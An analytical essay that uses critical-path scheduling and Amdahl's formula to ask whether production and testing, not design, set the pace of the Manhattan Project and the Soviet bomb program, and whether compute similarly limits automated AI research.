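# Production and testing as the slowest steps in crash programs, and whether compute is the slowest step in AI research

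## Crash programs, critical paths and the slowest step

A crash program is a project that spends far more than usual, often on several routes at once, to finish sooner. The best known built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and later ones produced spy satellites, Moon rockets and vaccines. The US Army was using the word "crash" by late 1940, when its Signal Corps built eighteen radar sets on a "crash" basis, outside the normal procurement channels.

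In every crash program, people have to work out what to build, then produce it and test whether it works. Production and testing take plants, materials and calendar time. Money helps most when it is spent on the step that sets the finish date, which is often not the step that looks hardest. A similar question about which step is slowest now applies to AI research, where AI systems are doing a growing part of the thinking but experiments still depend on a limited supply of chips.

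### Which steps set the finish date

The standard vocabulary comes from chemical plant construction. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959), Kelley and Walker described a method they had developed for the chemical company du Pont. The planner draws every job in a project as an arrow, joins the arrows in the order the work requires, and computes how early each job can start and how late it can end without delaying the project. A job is critical if the time available for it is exactly the time it takes, so a one-day delay in that job delays the whole project by a day. An unbroken chain of critical jobs from start to finish is a critical path, and its total duration sets the earliest finish date. Waiting for a delivery also counts as a job, so a step can be on the critical path while nobody is working on it.

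*Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines slack as the time an activity can slip before the delay affects the program's finish date. Engineers call the longest single step on the critical path the "long pole". Raymond Chen (2008), in *Microspeak*, a note on office slang at Microsoft, guesses that the phrase comes from tents, where the longest pole determines the height. A serial step is one that must wait for another step's result and that extra workers cannot split up.

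Suppose a government wants a device that contains a rare material. Its engineers take 6 months to design the device, its plants take 24 months to produce the material, and its test crews take 6 months to test the device. If each group starts only when the previous one has finished, the project takes 36 months, no stage has any slack, and production is the slowest step. If the engineers worked ten times faster, design would take 0.6 months and the whole project 30.6 months, a speed-up of 1.18. The same tenfold gain in production would instead cut the total to 14.4 months, a speed-up of 2.5.

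A government in a hurry would probably start production before the design is finished. If the plants can start making the material without a design, both steps begin on day one, production ends at month 24 and testing ends at month 30. The engineers finish at month 6, which leaves 18 months of slack. Making them ten times faster would now save no time, and they could take four times as long as planned without delaying the program. The overlap alone saves 6 months, slightly more than the tenfold faster design saved when the steps ran in order. Military planners call this concurrency, and *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988), a study by the US Congressional Budget Office, lists the shorter time to field a weapon as perhaps its most important advantage. The risk is that the design changes after production has started.

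About 10% of the jobs were critical in Kelley and Walker's first full trial, a $10 million chemical plant that they divided into 393 jobs. Of 156 deliveries and similar constraints, only seven were critical, and du Pont's regular schedulers had missed three of those. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the official one at no extra cost, and cutting another two months would have added 1% to the variable direct cost. Kelley and Walker supposed that a manager without this information would have quoted a huge price and launched an "across-the-board" crash program. Du Pont did not run the project by the team's schedules, so these gains were only calculated, but they still explain why a program can spend heavily and gain little.

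Kelley and Walker also gave each job a "crash duration", the shortest time the job can take at any price. They pointed out that as a planner shortens the critical jobs, other jobs become critical in their place. In the overlapping version of the invented project, design would become the longer of the two opening steps if production fell below 6 months. In practice, the slowest step can also change without anyone intending it. *Space Chicken*, a study of NASA science missions, reports that early in the design the critical path often runs through a part of the spacecraft, but the item that arrives last is often a scientific instrument.

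### Amdahl's formula

Computer designers faced the same arithmetic in the 1960s. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, argued against building computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions run in ordinary use were for what he called data management housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential work. A specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would then limit the machine to five to seven times the sequential processing rate, however many processors shared the other work.

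Amdahl put this in words, without equations. The formula that now carries his name is short. Let p be the share of the original time that stays as slow as before, and let everything else become k times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p) / k)

As k grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the speed-up approaches 1/p. In the invented project, with its steps in order, production and testing take 30 of the 36 months, so p is 0.83. Designing ten times faster makes the whole project 1.18 times faster, as before. Making design instantaneous raises that to 1.2 and saves another 0.6 months. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applied the formula to science as a whole. If AI made 40% of the work 90 times faster, science would go only about 1.65 times faster, close to the ceiling of 1.67.

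The formula holds for steps done one after another. Where steps overlap, the gain can be smaller, or even zero, as the case with slack showed. The formula also assumes a job of fixed size, which Gustafson (1988) objected to in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on 1,024 processors. Serial work made up 0.4 to 0.8% of the time, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. He explained that people with a bigger machine run a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the old problem faster, and that the serial part hardly grows.

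Amdahl's version seems right for a program with a single fixed goal, because a country that needs one device gains nothing from being able to design fifty. The choice is less clear for research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human judgement on unfamiliar problems as the serial share of AI-assisted work. It accepts Gustafson's point for routine problems, since more AI agents can get through more of them in the same time, even if they don't solve any single novel problem sooner.

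Thinking can also change p. In the invented project, a design that needed half the material would save up to 12 months, far more than drawing the old design faster could. The ceiling calculated from p therefore applies only to faster thinking about the same plan, and a better plan can exceed it.

### Three kinds of waiting

"Production" and "testing" are loose labels, and what money can do about them depends on what exactly people are waiting for.

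Sometimes they are waiting for a stock to build up:

time = quantity / rate

A plant that makes 6 kilograms a month needs 10 months to make 60. Two plants of that size need 5 months and ten need 1, so parallel work is very effective here. But plants produce nothing until they are built. If the 24 months of production in the invented project consist of 14 months of construction and 10 of operation, doubling the number of plants reduces the total to 19 months, and ten times as many plants reduce it only to 15. Past a certain point, faster construction saves more time than additional plants. A design that uses less material also helps, because the plants have less to make.

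Repeated testing follows a different rule:

time = number of cycles × turnaround time

Turnaround time runs from the start of a test to a result that can guide the next one. If each test depends on the result of the last, six one-month cycles take six months, whether there is one test crew or six. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Money can shorten the turnaround, for instance by keeping spare hardware ready at the test stand. It can also pay for testing several variants in each round, which may reduce the number of rounds. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation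 Epoch AI, adds that an accurate enough simulator of the production line would let the engineers test in parallel. A team with good judgement also needs fewer cycles, because it guesses better.

The last case is waiting for events that nobody controls, such as infections in a vaccine trial:

time = events needed / (people × risk per person per unit of time)

Suppose a trial needs 100 infections and has 20,000 volunteers, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of infection per month. About 20 volunteers will be infected each month, so the trial will take about 5 months, as long as the risk stays steady and most volunteers remain uninfected. Doubling the number of volunteers, or moving to a place where the disease is twice as common, would halve the wait. If the epidemic fades and the risk drops by half, the same trial will take about 10 months, and more laboratory work will not shorten it. Enrolling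 more people also does not shorten any period for which doctors must watch each volunteer afterwards.

Extra parallel effort therefore greatly shortens the time needed to accumulate stocks and events, at least once the plants are running and the volunteers have enrolled, but it shortens a series of tests that build on one another much less.

### The free-design test

Very different programs can be compared by asking how much sooner each would have finished if its design had been ready on day one. The calculation sets the design time to zero but keeps the actual plants, production rates, budgets and trial rules. Everything that was waiting for the design then starts earlier, which gives a new finish date. The invented project would have finished 6 months sooner if its steps ran in order, but no sooner if design and production overlapped. The time saved is the most that faster designers could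 have contributed.

"Design" here means the first complete design that goes into testing. A design that already included every correction would save more time, because those corrections come from testing. The test also covers only the design of the thing being built. Engineers also had to think about the factory, and doctors about the trial, so more thought might still have helped elsewhere in the program even if the saving were zero. The result is always an estimate, because each program ran only once.

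### Training runs, experiment compute and automated AI research

A modern AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output. A training run is the computation that sets these parameters. Chips pass a batch of examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the parameters slightly, then repeat the process with the next batch, many thousands of times. Thousands of chips can share the work of a single adjustment, but the adjustments have to happen one after another because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

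Researchers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and call the computing power that performs it compute. A training run lasts roughly as long as its total FLOP divided by the FLOP its chips perform per second, just as the time needed to accumulate a stock is its size divided by the rate of production. A frontier-scale run, one about as large as those behind the strongest current models, can take 3 months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

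Laboratories also use compute to serve customers and to try out ideas. The compute used to try out ideas is called experiment compute. A researcher who thinks a change to the training method would help might train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. Such an experiment uses little compute and is meant to predict how the change would affect a much larger model. The formula for repeated tests applies to these experiments. Their turnaround can be long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model among the practical obstacles to faster AI research.

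Automated AI research means that AI systems do the researchers' own work, from proposing an idea and writing the code to running the experiment and deciding what to try next. Chan and colleagues report that staff at leading AI companies already hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some hand over all their coding, though the systems still fail at some debugging that experienced people can do. They also made a rough estimate of how many researchers full automation could supply. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that would fill a person's 8-hour day. Dividing gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's, which may be too generous.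 Even so, the low end is far above the few thousand researchers that the leading companies employ, and it would bring AI research about as close to free design as any program has come.

But those researchers would also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs automated researchers, and leaves for later work how a laboratory would divide its chips between running them and other uses. Trammell notes that extra compute lets a laboratory run more streams of experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten a single stream.

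Nobody outside the companies can yet put a number on p for this kind of work. Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether compute would hold back automated research, and they know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs would hold it back.

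## The Manhattan Project's wait for uranium and plutonium

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the US Army's atomic bomb program, from September 1942. A bomb needed either enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody had enough of either. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that works in a bomb, so plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to enrich it by raising that share. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned ordinary uranium into plutonium. According to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*, each pound of plutonium took about 4,000 pounds of uranium. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs.

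The project committed to the plants before it had a bomb design, so design and production overlapped almost from the start. In December 1942, shortly before scientists began to gather at Los Alamos, its leaders decided to build three large plants, each using a different method. Groves explained in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that they expected at least one method to fail. None failed, but none did well enough for the project to safely drop the others.

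Most of the money went into production. The project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, including $1,188 million on Oak Ridge and $390 million on Hanford, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The two sites account for about 83.5% of the total, while Los Alamos cost $74 million, or 4%. Oak Ridge's total includes its headquarters, utilities and a research laboratory; the production plants alone, with Hanford, come to 74%. The historian Wellerstein (2013) notes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that nearly three-quarters of all spending was on "plant", which he takes to mean mainly construction and other one-off costs. But a step's cost is a poor guide to how long it took, so only the dates can show whether Los Alamos held up the rest of the project.

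### The uranium bomb

Los Alamos worked on two ways of setting off a bomb. The gun method fired one piece of material into another, using techniques that ordnance engineers already understood. Implosion used explosives to compress the material, and at first few people at the laboratory had much faith in it.

The uranium gun gave little trouble. *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones 1985), reports that the engineers had exact specifications by early 1944 and ordered three guns from a naval factory that March. They froze the design in late February 1945 and expected a usable weapon by July. The laboratory trusted the gun enough to skip a full-scale test, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design*. After February, then, what remained was to build the parts and wait for the uranium.

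The wait can be worked out from shipping figures that Wellerstein (2025) published in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, based on a once-secret appendix to the project's own history. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of enriched uranium. By 4 March 1945 Oak Ridge had shipped 26.4 kg to Los Alamos, and over the winter it had averaged about 0.2 kg a day. At that rate the rest would have taken

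(64 − 26.4) kg / 0.2 kg per day = 188 days

which gives a date of 8 September. In fact the total reached 64.3 kg on 17 July, after 135 days, because the average rate over the period rose to 0.28 kg a day. The last parts of the bomb were on Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers flew, by 30 July. The attack on Hiroshima followed on 6 August, 20 days after the stock had reached one bomb's worth.

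The table gives running totals for both materials, based on Wellerstein's figures. The uranium column interpolates between his dates, and the last column uses the weekly reading nearest to the end of each month. He read both sets of plutonium figures off old graphs and had to infer what the Hanford curve measured, so these are less certain than the uranium figures.

| End of month, 1945 | Enriched uranium shipped from Oak Ridge (kg) | Plutonium separated at Hanford (kg) | Plutonium received at Los Alamos (kg) |
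|---|---|---|---|
| February | 26 | 0.5 | no figure |
| March | 33 | 0.9 | no figure |
| April | 40 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| May | 48 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| June | 59 | 13.7 | 12.5 |
| July | 73 | 20.2 | 18.7 |
| August | 97 | 32.8 | 27.6 |

The uranium column is not broken down by plant. Oak Ridge had three enrichment plants, but all the uranium for Los Alamos went through the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, last, so the shipments are Y-12's output even when another plant had done the earlier enrichment. The US government's later accounts do not help here, because *Highly Enriched Uranium*, the Energy Department's production record, combines Y-12's output for 1945 and 1946.

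More money would not have bought more uranium by the summer of 1945. Groves proposed another gaseous diffusion plant and another building for Y-12, but he expected to finish them only by February 1946. That would still have been in time for use in the war, which many people thought would last until the summer of 1946.

### Groves's timetable of August 1944

On 7 August 1944 Groves gave General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a new timetable. If the Army had to rely on the gun-type bomb alone, the first would be ready by 1 August 1945, with one or two more by the end of the year. Atomic Archive's *Elimination of Thin Man* calls this the more certain part of the forecast. If experiments that Los Alamos had not yet done went well, Groves promised five to eleven implosion bombs between March and June 1945, and another twenty to forty by December.

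Groves predicted the date of the uranium bomb a year ahead and was right almost to the day. When production sets the schedule, the finish date follows from the stock and the rate, but Groves had hardly any rate to go on. By 7 October 1944 Oak Ridge had shipped only 2.6 kg, and over the next two weeks it added about 53 grams a day. At that pace the remaining 61 kg would have taken more than three years. In the summer of 1944 Y-12 had constant trouble, and K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, still lacked a satisfactory version of the porous barrier its whole process depended on. The Department of Energy's historians write that only the most optimistic people in the project would have made such a forecast.

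So Groves was predicting how fast unfinished plants would improve, and some of his accuracy was probably luck. Some may also have come from treating the date as a deadline, as Atomic Archive's *Reorganizing for the Final Push* describes it, since managers can push plants, parts and crews to meet a deadline. He was less accurate about the end of the year. He had expected two or three uranium bombs in all, but by 30 December Oak Ridge had shipped enough uranium for four.

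Still, Groves could commit to a date for the gun because he correctly expected that its design would not cause delay. His implosion forecast failed completely. No implosion bomb existed by the end of June, partly because material was short. Wellerstein counts 6.2 kg of plutonium for each bomb of the wartime type, so the 13.7 kg that Hanford had separated by then was enough for two, well short of five. But Groves had counted on using uranium as well as plutonium in these bombs, and on a design that needed less of either. The shortage was therefore partly a design failure, as Groves indicated in April 1945 when he told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that unsolved scientific difficulties meant each bomb would need more material.

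### What set the date of the plutonium test

The plutonium bomb is the hardest case for the claim that production was the slowest step. Los Alamos had planned to use plutonium in a gun too, and for a time this was the laboratory's first priority. In the spring of 1944 its scientists tested plutonium from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge and found an unwanted isotope, a variant of the element that would make the bomb go off too early. Plutonium from Hanford would contain far more of it. Building a plant to remove the isotope would have delayed the bomb by many months, so on 17 July the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun.

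By then, Hanford's first reactor was almost complete and its second was half built, though nobody had started the third, according to Atomic Archive's *Hanford's Role*. The project was thus building an enormous plant for a material it did not yet know how to use. This is the usual risk of concurrency, but the laboratory could hardly have found the problem much sooner. Until early 1944 it had only microscopic amounts of plutonium to work with, so the design had to wait for production.

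Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around implosion that same month, with one new division for the bomb and another for its explosives. Progress was slow, and in December 1944 the first tests of the favoured approach gave such poor results that Groves and James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project, decided to keep all the uranium for the gun-type bomb. The outlook improved in the new year, and laboratory leaders chose a model to manufacture at the end of February. They approved the design in March and set the test for 4 July.

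For most of that time, though, there would have been no plutonium for a finished implosion design. The first reactor started in September 1944, but xenon, a by-product of the reaction, absorbed neutrons and caused a delay of several months. Uranium then had to spend about three months in a reactor before workers could remove it and extract the plutonium. Hanford took out its first irradiated uranium on Christmas Day, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium on 2 February 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum. By 25 April the laboratory had received about 0.7 kg, and it did not have enough for one bomb until around 30 May.

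From then on, plutonium arrived sooner than the test needed it. By 27 June Los Alamos had received enough for two bombs, and by 11 July it had 16.2 kg. The project had bought a 214-ton steel container to recover the plutonium if the test failed. The container arrived at the test site in early June, but the scientists decided not to use it because they wanted better measurements of the explosion. By then they were also more confident that implosion would work and expected plenty more plutonium.

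Los Alamos still had to turn raw plutonium into a finished metal core, and the schedule for a later bomb suggests roughly how long that took. The laboratory had received enough plutonium for three cores by 1 August. On 10 August Groves (1945) wrote that the third implosion bomb was four days ahead of schedule and that its final components should leave New Mexico on 12 or 13 August. If no plutonium was lost or held back for experiments, the last stage took about 12 days. If the first core had taken the same time from 30 May, it would have been ready by about 11 June, five weeks before the laboratory used it in the test. It probably took longer, because the metallurgists had only just learned to process plutonium in quantity, so the margin may have been smaller.

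Jones's account of the scheduling also supports this. Groves had to intervene in April and May to speed up deliveries of explosive components and casings. In mid-June Oppenheimer told his group leaders that 13 July was the earliest possible date. On 30 June the committee in charge chose 16 July to allow more experiments, and two days later the laboratory moved the date to the 17th. Groves wanted an earlier date because the Allied leaders were about to meet at Potsdam, and his colleagues in Washington favoured the 14th. The test team answered that it still had problems with the implosion device and the wiring at the site, and was unsure when the plutonium would arrive. Preparations then went faster than expected, and the test took place on 16 July.

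The team's mention of plutonium is puzzling, since Los Alamos had by then received more than two bombs' worth. The team may have meant the finished core, which reached the test site on 12 July. Its other reasons all concern the device or the test, and they explain the delay from 4 to 16 July better than a shortage of material does. It is harder to tell whether the plutonium supply or work on the device determined the original date. Groves justified a test in early July by the plutonium he expected to have, and Jones links the feasibility of that date to Hanford's promise of large shipments from May. If Los Alamos had expected the plutonium in March, it might have pushed the explosives work harder over the winter, though it was already short of physicists and machinists.

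Plutonium supply held up the test until about the end of May or early June, and implosion work and test preparations held it up for the last few weeks. After the test succeeded, production was again the slowest step. Hanford separated 12.6 kg of plutonium in August, enough for one bomb about every 15 days.

### Getting more bombs from the same plants

While the stock was building up, people worked on changing both the 64 kg target and the production rate. If both had been fixed, new ideas could have done little to shorten the wait.

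The enrichment rate rose partly because managers found a better way to use the plants they had. The original plan treated each enrichment method as able to do all the enrichment itself, and until the spring of 1945 Y-12 did so, starting from natural uranium. In the summer of 1944, the project decided to build S-50 because research on another method, thermal diffusion, had progressed. S-50 was a small plant that enriched uranium only slightly, as a feeder for Y-12. K-25 later became a feeder too. The uranium entering Y-12 was then richer, so the same machines could produce more. S-50 cost $15.7 million, less than 1% of the total budget.

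Uranium shipments to Los Alamos rose from 0.2 kg a day over the winter to 0.63 kg a day between mid-July and mid-August. The Department of Energy's account gives much of the credit to Kenneth Nichols, who worked out the complicated feed schedule between the plants, and also credits better maintenance and chemistry at Y-12. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the new schedule, because more sections of the plants were starting up at the same time. If the rate had not increased after 4 March, Los Alamos would have had enough uranium for the Hiroshima bomb about seven and a half weeks later than it did.

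Bomb design could save material as well. In 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann calculated that a fast enough implosion would need less material than anyone had thought, and that the material could be less pure. The project began working seriously on implosion largely for this reason. In February 1944 a policy committee told President Roosevelt that there was a fair chance of a bomb that autumn if a method using a minimum of material proved feasible. The method had not proved feasible by then.

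After the July 1945 test in New Mexico, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb into several implosion bombs. Wellerstein recounts that Groves refused because he wanted the existing bomb ready as soon as possible. Reworking the uranium would have made more bombs from the same stock but delayed the first one.

Groves weighed the same trade-off again on 30 July, in a memorandum to Marshall that Gene Dannen has republished as *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*. He could switch to a design that combined plutonium and uranium and have slightly more bombs by mid-October. If he decided after 1 August, the change would at first set production back ten days, which the plants would make up in about a month. He held off because new designs can always bring new difficulties. But his plans for later in the year depended on the change. A memorandum of 24 July, held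 by the National Security Archive (1945), forecast a sharp rise to possibly seven bombs in December if the combined design was used. The material actually produced that December would have been enough for about three and a half bombs of the two wartime types. The comparison is rough, because Groves would have demanded a different output during the war, but it suggests how much of the planned increase was to come from the new design.

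The combined cores arrived after the war, when plutonium was scarce and uranium comparatively plentiful. An estimate Wellerstein quotes for the versions tested in 1948 implies that a given amount of plutonium could make two and a half to three times as many bombs as before. With enough uranium, a threefold saving would yield as many extra bombs as tripling Hanford's output. But the saving depended on design work that the laboratory did only after the first bombs of 1945. The counterpart in AI research is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute is needed to reach a given level of performance.

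### The free-design test for the two bombs

If Los Alamos had opened in 1943 with a complete design for the uranium gun, the bomb would have been ready at almost the same time, because Oak Ridge would still have shipped the last of the 64 kg of uranium around 17 July 1945. Starting with the design might have saved a few days if some part of the actual weapon was still unfinished in mid-July. The actual design was frozen almost five months before the last of the uranium shipped, so it could have been finished somewhat later without delaying the bomb, although making the parts took up some of that time.

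The time saved is larger for the plutonium bomb. If an implosion design had been ready from the start, and the explosives and test site prepared in advance, the test could have followed soon after the first 6.2 kg of plutonium reached Los Alamos. Allowing 12 days to make the core, the test would have been on about 11 June instead of 16 July. That saves five weeks out of the more than two and a half years since the decision to build the plants. Enough plutonium for the second core would have been available by 27 June. If the second bomb had then taken 20 days to reach its target, as the uranium bomb did, the attack on Nagasaki would have come in mid-July, a little over three weeks earlier than it did. The Soviet program came closer to this situation, because it had a description of the American implosion bomb long before it had the plutonium.

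These estimates assume plutonium for implosion and uranium for the gun, as in the actual project. But Groves and Conant had made that division because implosion was not working. A proven implosion design could also have used uranium, and Oppenheimer's proposal to make several bombs from the Hiroshima uranium implies that each would have needed no more than half of it, or 32 kg. Oak Ridge had shipped that much by 25 March. The project could then have tested a uranium implosion bomb in April and used the first 6.2 kg of plutonium in a weapon ready around 20 June, almost seven weeks before Hiroshima. This is the most speculative of the three estimates, because nobody had built a uranium implosion bomb, and Groves expected early versions to be only about two-thirds as effective as the plutonium one. Most of the extra gain would have come from needing less uranium per bomb, which faster work on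 the gun could not have achieved.

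## The Soviet bomb after the American design was known

Soviet spies gave Moscow a description of a plutonium bomb at about the time the Americans were proving that it worked. The Soviets still took four more years to test their first bomb, on 29 August 1949. Their program is the closest real example of the free-design test, because they had much of the thinking behind the weapon almost from the start.

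The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. He supplied key information on implosion and a sketch of the American bomb with its main dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on David Holloway's history of the Soviet program. The description reached Soviet intelligence around mid-1945. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, received the detailed plan in October. The test came 46 months after the later date.

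Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet bomb laboratory, told David Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, chose to copy the American design they had been given because they were under pressure to work quickly. Holloway recounts this in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) and adds that the copy was probably not exact.

On 1 December 1945 the Soviet Union decided to build its plutonium complex, and it tested a bomb about 45 months later. The Americans, starting without a design, had needed about 31 months. Nine of the 14 extra months came before the first Soviet production reactor started. The historian Michael Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no later country has beaten the Manhattan Project's time either. This suggests that production limits the pace even when the design is known, but it doesn't settle the question, because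 few of those countries could spend as freely as the United States.

### Ore, reactors and chemistry

The dates below come from two Russian accounts, Chernyshev (2025) and Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. Both are somewhat patriotic accounts by people who work for the institutions they describe, but they agree closely on the schedule.

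| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin's government sets up a committee to run a crash program | |
| 25 December 1946 | An experimental reactor starts in Moscow | 16 |
| 19 June 1948 | The first production reactor starts in the Urals | 18 |
| 22 December 1948 | A chemical plant starts separating plutonium | 6 |
| 29 August 1949 | The first bomb explodes at the Semipalatinsk test site | 8 |

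Uranium was short before the crash program even began. In the spring of 1944 Kurchatov reported that his laboratory had finished its theoretical research and now needed uranium for practical work, as Kovalchuk and colleagues recount. By Chernyshev's figures, Soviet mines produced 2 tons of uranium ore in concentrates that year and 7 tons in 1945. The experimental reactor would take nearly 50 tons of uranium and the production reactor another 150. Even if the concentrates had been pure uranium, the wait at the 1945 rate would have been

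(50 + 150) tons / 7 tons per year = about 29 years

So the Soviet program had to find a stock of uranium or greatly increase production. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that in August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where their uranium would come from. Groves had deliberately made it harder for them to get. A trust he ran controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, according to Gordin, and American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany about to come under Soviet control.

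A Soviet team that included Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town. Khariton later said that, according to Kurchatov, this saved a year on the experimental reactor. Chernyshev quotes the same remark as "several years". One year seems more likely, because in 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in their zone of Germany, and supply then grew fast. Foreign mines and stocks provided about 73% of the natural uranium they had accumulated by 1949. Their supply that year was 86% of the American supply.

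Holloway cites official figures for 1951 that show more than 600,000 people involved in the Soviet bomb project in some way. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and over 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. About 100,000 in total were at the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium complex.

The reactors also needed hundreds of tons of extremely pure graphite, which slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue in natural uranium. Between August and November 1946, Kurchatov's team assembled, measured and dismantled four trial reactors of increasing size. The fifth reactor sustained a chain reaction. Each trial therefore took less than a month, and all four took only about three and a half of the 16 months before the fifth reactor started. The team probably spent much of the remaining time waiting for uranium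 and graphite.

Kurchatov's laboratory began developing the production reactor in the spring of 1945, and construction was under way long before the experimental reactor achieved the first Soviet chain reaction. The production reactor reached its planned power within days of starting in June 1948, but according to the Nuclear Museum it did not operate satisfactorily until the autumn. Holloway recalled in his interview that problems closed it for a year. That is hard to reconcile with the other dates, since the chemical plant received its first irradiated uranium in December.

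A third plant, which turned the plutonium into metal, opened in February 1949. The complex had made enough plutonium for a bomb by mid-1949, and workers finished the metal parts in August, the month of the test.

The laboratory also completed its work on the weapon that summer, so these dates don't quite prove that a finished bomb was waiting for its plutonium. But how the government assigned people suggests that it saw the plants as the slower step. In 1947 Khariton's laboratory had 36 researchers and 86 engineers and technicians, while building the plutonium complex took 45,000 workers. In 1948 the laboratory was also due to start designing four other bombs, which the government probably would not have assigned if it had thought the designers were holding up the first one.

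### How much time the spies saved

Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's judgement that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which means the intelligence saved between 16 and 40 months. An unsigned article on Weapons and Warfare, a much weaker source, puts the saving at one to two years. In The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, says the intelligence helped the Soviets avoid false leads, but he gives no figure. In his 2018 interview, Holloway said only that Soviet physicists would have gone "more slowly" by themselves.

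Chernyshev thinks intelligence mattered most up to 1945 and the Soviets' own work afterwards. He also doubts that an earlier crash program would have produced a bomb much sooner, because the country had no uranium to work with.

Stolen information could have saved the Soviet project a year or more, even though uranium and plants set the pace, because the spies supplied more than a bomb design. In 1943, after learning that the first American reactor had run, Kurchatov decided to concentrate on plutonium, which determined what kind of plants to build. Fuchs later reported the isotope problem that had made the Americans abandon their plutonium gun. Soviet scientists could not yet have discovered this problem themselves because they had no suitable plutonium. Chemists gave Kurchatov micrograms for nuclear measurements only in December 1947.

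Without the warning, Khariton's laboratory might have designed a plutonium gun and learned in 1948 that it could not work. Los Alamos took a year to test an implosion bomb after abandoning its own plutonium gun, even though it had already done some work on implosion. The much smaller Soviet laboratory would probably have taken longer, so its bomb would have been ready some time after the plutonium was, making bomb design the slowest step.

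This is speculative, but it would explain how the American design could have saved the Soviets a year or more even though the date of their bomb depended on their production plants. Having the design removed a delay that would otherwise have come at the end. After that, an even better description of the bomb would probably have helped them very little.

If Kurchatov was right, 100 tons of German uranium oxide saved about a year on the first reactor, which is close to the low end of the estimates of the time saved by everything the spies supplied. The two savings can't necessarily be added together, because finishing the reactor a year sooner need not bring the test forward by a year.

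### How much of "production" was design work

The Soviets still had design work to do after they obtained the American plans. Beria suspected for years that the intelligence was disinformation, and Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about it, so he proposed promising lines of research and the physicists did the work independently. Khariton's laboratory detonated more than 100 tons of explosives while developing the bomb, in hundreds of scaled-down experiments and dozens that used a ton each. Some of these tests would have been necessary even if the Soviets had trusted the plans completely, because engineers had to learn to make the parts. The checking was expensive, but most of it happened while other people were building the plants, so it probably added little time to the project.

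A more serious problem for the comparison is that building a plant is itself design work. The Soviets had to work out the size and spacing of the uranium blocks, how to purify the graphite, and how to extract plutonium from intensely radioactive metal. Chernyshev says the plutonium complex worked on a scale ten billion times larger than the laboratory research behind it. The extraction process was not ready for industrial use until the summer of 1948, about when the reactor started. Good judgement about the plants could also save a lot of time. Kurchatov insisted on graphite reactors over the objections of a colleague who favoured heavy water, and Kovalchuk and colleagues report that the graphite route was expected to produce industrial plutonium a year earlier.

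The delay in enriching uranium shows this even more clearly. Holloway says that the Soviets would have built the simpler gun-type uranium bomb first if they had had the material. But their enrichment plants were harder to get working than their plutonium production. The first large plant produced uranium enriched to 75% only in November 1949, after the plutonium test, and no Soviet bomb used enriched uranium until 1951.

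Faster thinking about the bomb's design would have saved little time, but faster thinking about reactors and enrichment might have saved months or even years. The free-design test leaves out that second kind of saving, which matters for AI too because automated researchers could work on data centres and the software that runs the chips, as well as on new models.

But plant designers also had to wait for materials. Kurchatov needed tons of uranium and graphite before he could learn anything from his four trial reactors, and the chemists needed plutonium from a reactor. Better theory might have reduced the number of trials, but the Soviets would still have had to produce the materials for the rest.

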